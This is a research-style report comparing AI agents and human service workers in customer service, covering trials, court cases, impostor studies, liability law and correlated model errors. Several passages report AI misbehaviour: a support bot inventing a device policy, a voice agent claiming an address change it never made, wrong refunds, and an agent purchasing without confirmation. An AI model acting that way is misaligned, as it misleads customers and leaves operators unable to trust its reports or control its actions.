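Two large experiments replaced the person on the phone altogether and got opposite results. In the first, a Chinese consumer lender used automated callers to chase late payments. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed cases from April 2021 onwards in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* The automated caller was much more limited than a current AI agent. It spoke in an obviously synthetic voice, sorted what the borrower said into seven categories and replied mostly with scripted lines. If a borrower shouted or complained about the calls, it moved on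 to its closing words.

The lender took a random sample of borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time. Human callers handled half of them from the start, and the automated caller rang the other half for four days before people took over. After the first day, the automated caller had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue money than human callers had, and by the fourth day the gap was 12 points. Human callers then closed most of the gap, but 0.7 points remained a year later. Borrowers who had first heard from the automated caller were also 2.3 points more likely to miss their next payment than the others, 60 percent of whom missed it.

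Some of the difference came from how often human callers phoned borrowers. But even on the first call a borrower answered, the automated caller got a promise to pay 21 percentage points less often than human callers did, and borrowers were less likely to keep the promises they made to it. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding.

The lender measures success by money collected, which favours putting pressure on borrowers. Until April 2022, human callers were much more likely than the automated caller to ring a borrower's "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues, in the first few days. The lender then stopped such calls before the fifth day. Human callers' lead in money collected by the fourth day was 13.3 points before the change and 9.4 points after it, so part of their earlier lead apparently came from a tactic that borrowers would be unlikely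 to consider better service.

For the second experiment, Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company that received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. An AI agent called Anna interviewed applicants using the same guide as the human recruiters, and told them at the start that it was an AI. Recruiters made all the hiring decisions. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, the main comparison covers 53,660 applications because it excludes a group who could choose their interviewer.

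The AI agent's applicants received job offers more often than those whom recruiters interviewed (9.73 percent versus 8.70 percent), though recruiters had predicted that the agent would do worse. Its applicants were also 18 percent more likely to start work and 17 percent more likely to stay at least a month. Among applicants who could choose, 78 percent picked the AI agent. However, 5 percent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7 percent of interviews had technical trouble.

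Recruiters took part in their own interviews but only reviewed the AI agent's, and this difference may account for some of the extra offers. It cannot easily explain why more of the people hired stayed. Brian Jabarian, one of the study's authors, took an unpaid advisory post after the study at the recruitment company, which had played no part in the analysis. A revised version of the paper by Jabarian and Henkel (2026) adds that the extra hires were no less productive. It attributes the AI agent's advantage to consistency, because applicants are harder to compare when many recruiters conduct the same interview in different ways.

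Technology is an obvious explanation for the opposite results, since the interviewer could hold a conversation and the debt collector barely could, but the tasks also differed in what the other person wanted. An applicant wants the interview to go well and so has reason to answer fully, while a late borrower would rather end the call and avoid paying. Because the experiments differed in both technology and task, they can't show which mattered more. Customer service includes both kinds of task. Taking the details of a faulty delivery is like an interview, while persuading an angry customer to accept a refusal is closer to debt collection.

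### Comparisons from 2026

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports on a newer trial that compared an AI sales agent with human staff. The agent, Javo, ran on 100 websites from May to September 2026. Twenty of them, mostly hotels, holiday rentals and furniture shops, already had staff answering live chats. These 20 sites randomly showed visitors a chat with either their staff or Javo, which introduced itself as an AI.

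During staffed hours, 11.26 percent of visitors who chatted with Javo went on to buy, book or leave a useful enquiry, compared with 11.20 percent of those who chatted with staff. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5 percent worse than staff to 6 percent better. Satisfaction was 4.42 out of 5 for Javo and 4.43 for staff. A conversation with Javo cost 6 cents, and one with staff cost $3.40.

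This study is the most direct support here for the claim that a recent AI agent can match ordinary workers, at least in sales, but it needs independent confirmation. Tannenbaum, the sole author, runs the company that sells Javo and reports neither advance registration nor an outside statistical review. The two chat windows also looked different, so they may have attracted different visitors. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15 percent of Javo's messages and 0.56 percent of another AI agent's, but there is no matching figure for staff.

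Telling customers they are talking to an AI can change the result. Choi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which automated callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient workers, but their success rate fell by about 80 percent when they disclosed at the start that they were AI. Javo and the interviewer both said they were AI and still did well. A trial has to include disclosure to show what a business would get if it had to tell its customers. Hiding who is answering tests only the conversation itself.

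A registered trial called *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments* uses the first approach. Each student plays a customer in 30 scenarios, half with service workers and half with an AI agent, without knowing which is which. Researchers using this kind of design could also check the answers, since they write the scenarios. Trials with real customers seldom include such a check.

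Another experiment compared an AI with no extra help. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) offered households a chatbot for appealing their property tax. The share who filed an appeal without hiring someone rose from 41.4 to 50.5 percent, with smaller gains among less advantaged households. For people who would otherwise never reach an adviser, this comparison is more useful than one with a trained worker, but it doesn't show that the chatbot's advice was as good as an adviser's.

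### What satisfaction and repeat contact leave out

Apart from the audit of Javo, none of these trials reported how often the AI told customers something false, and none reported it for the workers. Ratings are a poor substitute because only 17 percent of the Taobao chats received one, and a customer can be pleased with a wrong answer. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking invented a 48-hour cancellation period in a simulated airline task, and a real passenger might have rated it highly.

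Repeat contact comes closer to measuring whether the problem was solved, but it misses customers who believe a wrong answer or give up. An AI agent that confidently told customers they had no right to a refund might therefore reduce the repeat contact rate. The measure also counts people who return for good reasons, such as checking on a refund that is on its way.

Rare failures are even harder to detect. Suppose an AI agent revealed another customer's address in one of every 20,000 chats. The supervised group at Taobao had 11,507 standard requests during the trial, so the chance of even one leak would have been about 44 percent, and a single leak would not have changed any of the averages. Taobao handles up to a million chats on its busiest days. If the AI agent took the same 5.8 percent of them, it would leak about three addresses on such a day.

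The requests in these trials also tend to be easy. More than 70 percent of the experiments on AI and work reviewed in *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) used simple, well-defined tasks. At Taobao, the other 94 percent of chats went to workers, so the trial doesn't show how the AI agent would have handled them.

The AI in a published trial is usually out of date as well. Taobao's AI agent dates from 2024, and the automated debt collector is several years older. Current models would probably cause fewer technical escalations, which made up 44 percent of the AI agent's chats at Taobao. It is less clear whether they would have pleased the customers who gave low ratings when nothing had visibly gone wrong. Better technology also changes the work left for people. The lender's most effective upgrade helped its automated caller collect 3 percentage points more in the first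 five days, but the human callers who took over afterward collected about 3 points less because the remaining borrowers were harder to persuade.

### Companies' own comparisons

Businesses more often publish a simpler comparison of the results of all the AI agent's contacts with those of all the workers' contacts. Compare the Cloud's *Customers Rate AI Support Higher When They Don't Know It's AI* reports one from Gradient Labs, which sells AI agents. Citing data from more than 32 million users, the company says its AI agents consistently get higher satisfaction scores than human teams, as long as customers don't know they are dealing with an AI. A large sample doesn't make up for the lack of random assignment, because if the AI agents get the easy requests, they can score higher even if they would do worse than workers on the same requests.

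The Taobao data show how different the two sets of requests can be. About 73 percent of the chats the AI agent finished alone were about payments, compared with only 7 percent of all chats. Problems after a sale, such as returns and repairs, made up 3 percent of the chats it finished alone but nearly half of all chats. Comparing the agent's unaided chats with the workers' ordinary chats would therefore mostly mean comparing payment questions with disputes over goods.

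## Case reports: serious failures and who answers for them

The trials at Taobao and elsewhere were too small to reveal a failure that occurs once in tens of thousands of contacts. Court rulings, lawsuits and news stories sometimes describe such failures in detail, including who bore the cost.

### A bereavement fare

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip.

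The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online in British Columbia, set out the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Moffatt paid 794.98 Canadian dollars to fly out and 845.38 to fly home, and applied for the refund within a week. After almost three months of emails, an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

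The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", but did not explain why. Taken literally, this argument would also have excused the airline for anything its service workers said. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission".

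Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts. Rivers accepted all of them:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
2. The chatbot's statement was misleading.
3. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. Customers have no reason to trust one part of a website more than another, or to check one part against another.
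5. Moffatt lost money by relying on it, and would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees. On the ruling's own figures, the damages should have been $670.88. Although he had time to check, Rivers made two $10 mistakes in adding up the fares, both in Air Canada's favour, and one led him to change a total that Moffatt had calculated correctly.

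Journalists often cite the case as an example of AI inventing a policy. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, writes that the chatbot "made up" the policy and that the airline had to return $880, the amount Moffatt claimed. But Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it 19 days before the release of ChatGPT. It may well have been an older kind of chatbot that returns prewritten answers, in which case a person wrote the wrong answer.

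### Answers that AI made up

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, found that it logged them out whenever they switched devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that those who contacted support got an email from "Sam" saying this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

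No such policy existed, and Sam was an AI. The company was investigating a bug that logged users out. Users shared their experiences on Reddit and Hacker News, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a company co-founder, apologised for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot".

A limit on devices is a plausible rule for a software subscription, so a customer had little reason to doubt it. Anyone who believed the email would have stopped reporting the fault, and the company would have taken longer to find it. A human service worker could have made the same bad guess, but a customer who wrote in again might have reached a different worker.

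In a German case from 2026, Aesthetify, a company that offers Botox injections and laser treatments, had a chatbot on its website to answer questions and make appointments. When asked about the two managing directors, the chatbot credited both with specialist titles in cosmetic surgery and cosmetic medicine, according to Eckert (2026) in *Liability for AI*. Both are doctors, but neither holds these titles.

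According to the judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the website had never described the directors as specialists. It had, however, advertised the specialist titles of other doctors, some of whom no longer worked there. The chatbot may have applied those titles to the directors. A patient who believed it could have chosen a doctor because of training the doctor did not have.

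### Workers who let impostors in

Service workers often decide who gets access to a customer's account. *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) measured how often they let in the wrong person. The Princeton researchers opened ten prepaid accounts with each of five American phone companies. In 2019 their assistants phoned the companies, playing impostors who knew little more than the customer's name and number, and asked to move the number to a new SIM card, the chip that links a phone number to a handset. Whoever controls the number also receives the passcodes that banks and websites send to it.

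The assistants took over 39 of the 50 numbers:

| Company | Numbers taken over (of 10) | Worker accepted a weak identity check | Caller passed no check at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| T-Mobile | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Verizon | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Tracfone | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| US Mobile | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The workers at the first three companies seem to have followed the rules, which allowed a caller to fail several checks and still get in by passing a single weak one. An AI agent that followed the same rules perfectly would have let in the same impostors.

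At the other two companies, the assistants could not pass any of the checks, so the workers should have refused all 20 requests. They granted 9, or 45 percent. With so few calls, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 26 to 66 percent. The companies' software also let workers make the change without a successful check.

The consequences could go beyond the phone account. Lee and colleagues examined 145 websites that send passcodes by phone and found 17 where an impostor with the victim's number could take over an account without knowing the password. The risk fell largely on poorer customers, who are more likely to have prepaid phones.

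Real criminals might have succeeded more often, because the assistants followed a fixed script and made no special effort to persuade anyone. But the result applies only to prepaid accounts, which were about a fifth of American mobile connections at the time. The researchers tried just three contract accounts and found tentative signs of stronger checks. Jessica Rosenworcel, then acting head of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), overlooked the limit to prepaid accounts when she said that four out of five such attempts "in the United States are successful". Lee and colleagues quote her remark on the study's website.

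T-Mobile dropped one of its weak checks after seeing the results. The FCC adopted stricter rules in November 2023, more than four years after the calls. In July 2024, it postponed compliance until another federal office finished a review, according to TLP's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024).

A help desk that serves a company's own staff can do even more damage. Clorox, an American maker of bleach and other household goods, suffered a major cyberattack in 2023. In July 2025 it sued Cognizant, the IT services company it had hired to run its help desk, alleging that help-desk workers had given hackers employees' passwords without checking who was calling. The lawsuit includes partial transcripts of three calls, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025).

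Cognizant denies responsibility, saying that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk tasks and that it performed them reasonably. CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication* quotes an executive who called Clorox's own security system "inept". *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the $380 million suit go ahead. The ruling did not settle whether the allegations are true.

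People can also manipulate AI agents into breaking their rules. A company that counts human or AI failures without weighting them by severity would score a lost bereavement discount the same as a password given to a hacker.

### Why counting cases does not work

One case can show that a kind of failure happens and how much harm it can do, but not how often it happens. Air Canada's chatbot may have given the same wrong answer to thousands of bereaved passengers or to very few. The news stories about Cursor don't report how many of Sam's other emails were correct. The Princeton study does give a rate, because the researchers chose the calls in advance and counted every result.

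Comparing counts of published cases for AI agents and service workers would not help either, because the two kinds of failure are not equally likely to become public. In the 2004 Medicare test, workers usually gave the wrong answer about a $600 credit, which is close to the sum Moffatt lost. Most real callers who got the wrong answer probably never found out.

Customers who did find out would have struggled to prove it. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada the same day, and a service worker quoted a fare of about $380 each way, but the tribunal had no evidence that the worker said anything about applying after the trip. If the worker had given the wrong rule instead of the chatbot, Moffatt would have needed a recording of the call, which the airline would have held. Clorox says it has recordings, but few customers do.

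A chat or an email leaves the customer with a written record, so cases brought by customers tend to over-represent chatbots. Journalists may add to this bias, since a chatbot's mistake is more novel than a clerk's. But some AI failures stay hidden too. If Cursor's users had not discussed their experiences online, many of them might still think the one-device rule was real.

News stories can also get the cause of a failure wrong. Goldman quotes the head of a security company as saying that Klarna, a Swedish payments company, changed its mind about replacing its service workers after complaints that its chatbot made things up. Klarna's chief executive gave a different reason.

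### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

In early 2024 Klarna introduced a customer service chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, and soon announced that it did the work of 700 people. In May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting so that customers could always reach a person. Made-up answers do not seem to have been the main problem. Ivanova reports that Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the chatbot in 2024, praised it for not making things up but found it "underwhelming" because it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to a person. An analyst quoted by Customer Experience Dive says customers complained of generic answers and Klarna had lost workers who knew the business.

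The reversal was much smaller than the headlines suggested. At the time, Klarna had taken on two freelance service workers in a pilot, and a spokesperson said the company was "very much still AI-first". By February 2026 Klarna said the chatbot was doing the work of 800 people, and Siemiatkowski expected the whole workforce to shrink from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, according to Fortune (2026).

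Klarna also reported that customer satisfaction had not fallen after it introduced the chatbot, and later that satisfaction with the chatbot was "on-par" with that for people. These reports do not necessarily contradict Siemiatkowski. If most requests are simple, average satisfaction can stay steady while customers with difficult problems get worse service. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened unless Klarna publishes results for each type of request.

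In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot". The following month it cancelled the cuts and apologised. A spokesperson told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank did not say that the bot had given poor service.

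The bank had said that the bot reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying calls were rising and managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. Both accounts could be true if demand grew faster than the bot could handle it.

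Even if the bank's figure was right, it was a weak argument for cutting 45 jobs. If 45 people shared 2,000 calls a week, each would take about 44, or nine per working day. Unless the calls were very long, far fewer people could have handled them. The bank apparently made its mistake in planning staffing, and the episode provides almost no evidence about how well the bot dealt with customers.

### Who is liable

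Courts and regulators have so far applied existing law to chatbots and held the company responsible. In Moffatt's case, Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, like any ordinary page. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm reached a similar result in the Aesthetify case. It rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). Härting, a German law firm, explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct.

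Moffatt had to show that the airline had been careless and that this had cost Moffatt money. Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued under unfair competition law, which does not require a consumer association to find a customer who has lost anything. The association won an order to stop the false statements, which protects future patients but does not compensate past ones.

In the United Kingdom, a business is responsible for its AI agent's actions just as it is for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a business up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

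Under all of these rules, a company cannot defend itself simply by saying that a service worker might have made the same mistake. A low failure rate could still help in a negligence case, as evidence that the company had taken reasonable care, but Air Canada offered no such evidence. A low failure rate would probably help little in a case like Aesthetify's, where the question is whether the statement was misleading.

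Neither ruling is a strong precedent. The British Columbia tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. The Hamm judgment was not yet final in June 2026, when an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice was open, according to the law firm CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). But both reached the same conclusion under different laws, and it is hard to see why a company should escape responsibility by replacing a person with software it chose.

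Liability may still do little to prevent small losses. Moffatt spent 15 months getting $812 from Air Canada, and most people would have given up. Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong rule to 1,000 customers, who lose $650 each. If only one brings a claim, the company pays about $800 for an error that cost its customers $650,000. Fines and claims by consumer associations matter more in such cases because they do not require each customer to pursue a claim.

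A company that has to pay may try to recover the money from whoever supplied the AI agent. The Clorox suit shows how hard that can be even when the supplier provides human agents. Cognizant's defence depends largely on what Clorox hired it to do, and a software supplier could make a similar argument about its own contract.

### Laws on reaching a person

Other laws are meant to get the customer to a service worker before a mistake does harm. Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service, passed in December 2025, covers large companies and suppliers of essential services. They may not rely on automated answering alone and must provide a person to any customer who asks for one. On average, they must answer 95 percent of these requests within three minutes. Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt.

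The European Union has no equivalent rule for all customer service, but since June 2026 an EU directive on financial services sold at a distance has given consumers who deal with a chatbot or similar tool the right to ask for a person before they sign a contract, and in some cases afterwards. Under EU data protection law, people can also ask for human intervention when a company uses software alone to make a decision with serious effects, such as refusing a loan. Most questions about a late parcel would not qualify. The EU's AI Act requires that people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious, so a support bot that signs its emails "Sam" would need to disclose that it is an AI.

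California's 15-minute rule takes effect on 1 January 2027. In July 2025, two US senators introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act. The bill proposed that businesses disclose their use of AI and transfer customers on request to a service worker in the United States.

Time limits are easier to enforce than accuracy, but companies can meet them without helping many more people. Canada's tax agency once met a two-minute standard by keeping callers out of the queue. A company covered by a similar law could hide the option to speak to a person deep in a menu, so that fewer customers ask. It could also press its workers to finish calls faster, which would make their answers less accurate. Customers who reach a person may still get a wrong answer, as the test calls to Medicare and the Canadian tax agency showed.

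Still, customers do want such a right. In Gartner's 2026 survey, 87 percent called access to a person essential, although fewer may be willing to wait in a queue for one. In the same survey, 50 percent thought generative AI made their dealings with companies easier. When Gartner asked people who were unwilling to use AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was the ability to switch to a person. In the recruitment experiment in the Philippines, most applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer. Many people seem willing to start with an AI as long as they can switch to a person.

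The survey also found that customers had been about three times more likely to use an outside AI tool such as ChatGPT for their latest service problem than the company's own chatbot. If an outside tool invents an airline's refund policy, the airline has said nothing for which a court could hold it responsible, but the tool's maker might be liable. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for an AI search summary that wrongly accused a publisher of running subscription scams (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The court rejected the defence that users could check for themselves, according to *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). Rivers had rejected much the same argument from Air Canada. But the claimant in Munich was the defamed publisher, so a passenger who lost money by believing such a summary would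 have to bring a different claim.

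## Comparing the error profiles of scripted workers and AI agents

Court cases show how much a single failure can cost, but a company choosing between service workers and an AI agent has to weigh every kind of failure. The table compares the two error profiles. The last column shows which side has a failure rate measured by researchers or auditors, rather than only described examples.

| Dimension | Service workers | AI agents | Measured rate |
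|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge errors | Often wrong on hard general questions, usually right about a caller's own account | Fail many hard simulated tasks and fewer easy ones | Both |
| Skipped steps | Give incomplete answers; some skip identity checks | Often leave out required disclosures | Both |
| Invention | Guess, or misread a script | Make up policies, figures and completed actions | AI agents |
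| Inconsistency | Different workers answer the same question differently | The same system succeeds at a task, then fails at it | Both |
| Misconduct | Cut callers off or take revenge on rude ones | Take actions that nobody authorised | Neither |
| Manipulation by outsiders | Hand accounts to impostors | Break rules when somebody tricks them | Workers |
| Unequal treatment | In some settings, reply less often to Black customers | Understand some accents and dialects less well | Both, for different problems |
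| Admitting uncertainty | May guess instead of checking | Can often rate their own confidence sensibly | AI agents |
| Detection and correction | Employers review a few calls per worker and retrain people | Software can log every step, and one change reaches every contact | Both, in part |

Even where the last column has "both", the two sides nearly always faced different tasks, so the rates don't show which side is better.

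### Wrong answers, skipped steps and inventions

Knowledge errors depend heavily on the question, so the choice of questions can determine whether workers or AI agents appear to do better. In test calls, workers' accuracy ranged from 4 percent on doctors' billing questions to 81 percent on the easiest Medicare question. The best AI agents now complete about half of the simulated bank tasks and 80 percent of the airline ones.

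Human workers and AI agents both often skip steps too, but an employer's software can prevent some of these errors. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 voice systems on 100 simulated calls to an electricity company's billing line, with two to four requests per call. The AI agents obeyed the rule against using or disclosing account information before checking the caller's identity in 99.0 percent of calls, but made exactly the required account changes in only 54.8 percent. The identity rule was easier to follow because the company's tools blocked access to an account until the caller had passed the check. Two of the phone companies whose workers let in impostors had no such block in their software, but a company could add one for its workers.

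Fabrications by AI agents are better documented than those by workers. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice agent that told a customer "I've updated your shipping address" without calling any tool. Workers also guess and misread, but nobody has counted how often they claim to have made a change they haven't made. AI agents probably do this more often, because a worker who hasn't made a change generally knows it, but this is a guess.

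AI agents are particularly prone to mistakes about money. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) checked 15 models for broken rules on simulated airline tasks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, although the newest models broke far fewer rules overall.

### Misconduct, manipulation and doubt

Some workers take revenge on rude customers. Meyer and colleagues' AI agents completed slightly more calls from angry customers than from calm ones (30.4 versus 27.8 percent), but the angry and calm customers made different requests. The agents also transferred 7.6 percent of the angry callers and 4.1 percent of the calm ones to a person, although no call required a transfer.

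An AI agent can take unauthorised actions without any ill will toward the customer. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator, a general-purpose AI agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Nobody knows how often AI agents do this in customer service, or how often workers sabotage calls.

The only measured rate of manipulation by outsiders is for workers, and it comes from the impostor calls to phone companies. None of the studies described here tested an AI agent with the same calls. An impostor who reaches a careful worker can hang up and try another one. An AI agent may respond to the same trick the same way each time, so a trick that works may keep working until the company notices.

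The evidence on admitting uncertainty mostly concerns AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after a task how confident it was that it had succeeded. A well-calibrated agent succeeds at 80 percent of the tasks for which it reports 80 percent confidence. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. On the customer service tasks, newer models are also generally better at reporting higher confidence when they succeed than when they fail, which an employer could use to escalate doubtful cases. Newer models have not improved at distinguishing their successes from their failures on a second test, which consists of general research and file-handling tasks.

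Reporting a confidence figure to a researcher is different from telling a customer "I'm not sure". Auditors have not asked workers for such a figure, and the Canadian tax agency's scorecard discouraged its workers from stopping to check.

### How errors add up

People often argue that AI errors are more dangerous because workers make their mistakes separately, while one model repeats the same mistake everywhere. The argument concerns the spread of errors, not their average number. For contacts that all have the same chance of an error, the variance of the total is:

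Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

- N is the number of contacts.
- p is the probability of an error in any one contact.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between errors in two different contacts, averaged over all pairs. It is 0 when an error in one contact gives no information about the others, and 1 when all the contacts go right or wrong together.

The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is the square root of the variance. Take 100,000 contacts a month and an error rate of 2 percent. The average is 2,000 errors whatever the value of ρ. If errors are independent:

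100,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 1,960, and √1,960 ≈ 44

If ρ is 0.01:

1,960 × (1 + 99,999 × 0.01) ≈ 1,962,000, and √1,962,000 ≈ 1,400

If errors are independent, nearly every month will have between 1,900 and 2,100 of them. With a correlation of just 0.01, the company might have 600 errors in half its months and 3,400 in the rest. Or it might have 1,800 errors in 49 months out of 50 and 11,800 in the other. Both patterns have the same average and ρ, and practically the same standard deviation, but the second is much more likely to take a company by surprise. Such a small correlation matters because the formula multiplies it by the number of contacts.

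### Do workers really err separately?

Each worker has habits, so errors cluster by person. Suppose 500 workers take 200 contacts each, with a correlation of 0.1 between contacts handled by the same worker and none between workers. The bracket in the formula becomes 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, and the standard deviation rises from 44 to about 200. Each careless worker adds little to the spread because they handle only 200 contacts.

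A shared script affects every worker who uses it. In the 2004 Medicare test, 55 of 70 callers got a wrong answer to the same question about income. Across the test's six questions, the correlation between errors on two calls about the same question was at least 0.14, because workers did much worse on one question than on the rest. This correlation doesn't estimate ρ for the whole line, since it doesn't apply to calls about different questions, but it is large enough to rule out workers erring independently.

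The other half of the argument is also too simple, because a single model doesn't always repeat its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times with the same instructions, and turned off the setting that makes a model's wording vary where the model allowed it. They scored consistency on each task as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, while four successes and one failure score 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Meyer and colleagues ran each of their calls three times, with different background noise. For the median voice system, 45 of the 100 calls succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

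All 14 voice systems failed the same three calls, in which the customer's bills were up to date but an instalment on a separate payment plan was overdue. One of the company's tools reported only unpaid bills, so it returned zero. The AI agents repeated the zero instead of checking the other tool, which had the answer. The systems came from many developers but shared the company's instructions and tools. A service worker looking at the same misleading field could easily have made the same mistake.

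A bad policy document or database field can mislead both workers and AI agents. An AI agent's contacts also share a single model, so ρ is probably higher for an AI agent than for a workforce with the same documents and tools. None of the studies described here has estimated ρ for either in a working contact centre.

### Different models, similar mistakes

A company might try to avoid shared errors by using models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that the problem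 may not disappear as models improve.

Language models also shared errors in newer tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics, and all 67 failed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2 percent). Voting could not have corrected those answers, though a few of the 17 problems may have had faulty answer keys.

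Shared errors matter most when a company uses one model to check another. If two models wrongly accept a false statement with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept it is:

p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here r is the correlation between the two models' errors on the same statement, which is different from ρ. Suppose each model accepts 5 percent of false statements. If their errors are independent, the second model catches 95 percent of the first one's mistakes. It catches 70 percent if r is 0.26 and 61 percent if r is 0.36.

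*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured those two correlations in 15 models, using the models' internal activity rather than their written answers. The higher correlation was for pairs from the same family of models and the lower one for pairs from different families. In practice, mixing families helped even less than the example suggests. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one method of reading the activity and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than their family.

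Little research compares models with people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Because the models shared errors, their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. Across three versions of the test, the figure was 2.2 to 2.5 for the models and 4.0 to 5.8 for panels of ten people.

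That comparison favours people because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so a mistake that most people shared would count as correct. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a forecasting study, avoids this problem by checking answers against real events. The errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research on different questions, but the gap is large. However, forecasters do not share a script, so they may be much more independent than service workers.

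### When many employers use the same model

Economists and philosophers have studied what happens when many organisations rely on the same algorithm, or "algorithmic monoculture". Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) found, as *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises it, that society can end up worse off even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than every alternative. Suppose two firms hire in turn from the same applicants. If both use one ranking, the second firm gets the runner-up, even if the ranking placed that person too high. If the second firm makes its own judgement of the applicants, it may find somebody good whom the ranking had wrongly placed near the bottom.

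Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman worried more about the rejected applicant, and called such widely used systems algorithmic leviathans. An applicant whom one employer rejects arbitrarily can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same arbitrary rule, it can shut that person out of a whole field. Rishi Bommasani, Creel and others studied this pattern, which they called outcome homogenisation, in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), and suggested that systems built from the same components are more likely to produce it.

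Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs. Each of 20 firms chose a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. Around 20 percent of applicants got no interview. The figure would have been about 0.3 percent if each firm had ranked applicants at random, and 75 percent if all the firms had ranked them identically. But random ranking is an odd standard of fairness, because all the firms had the same vacancy and some applicants were presumably unsuitable for it.

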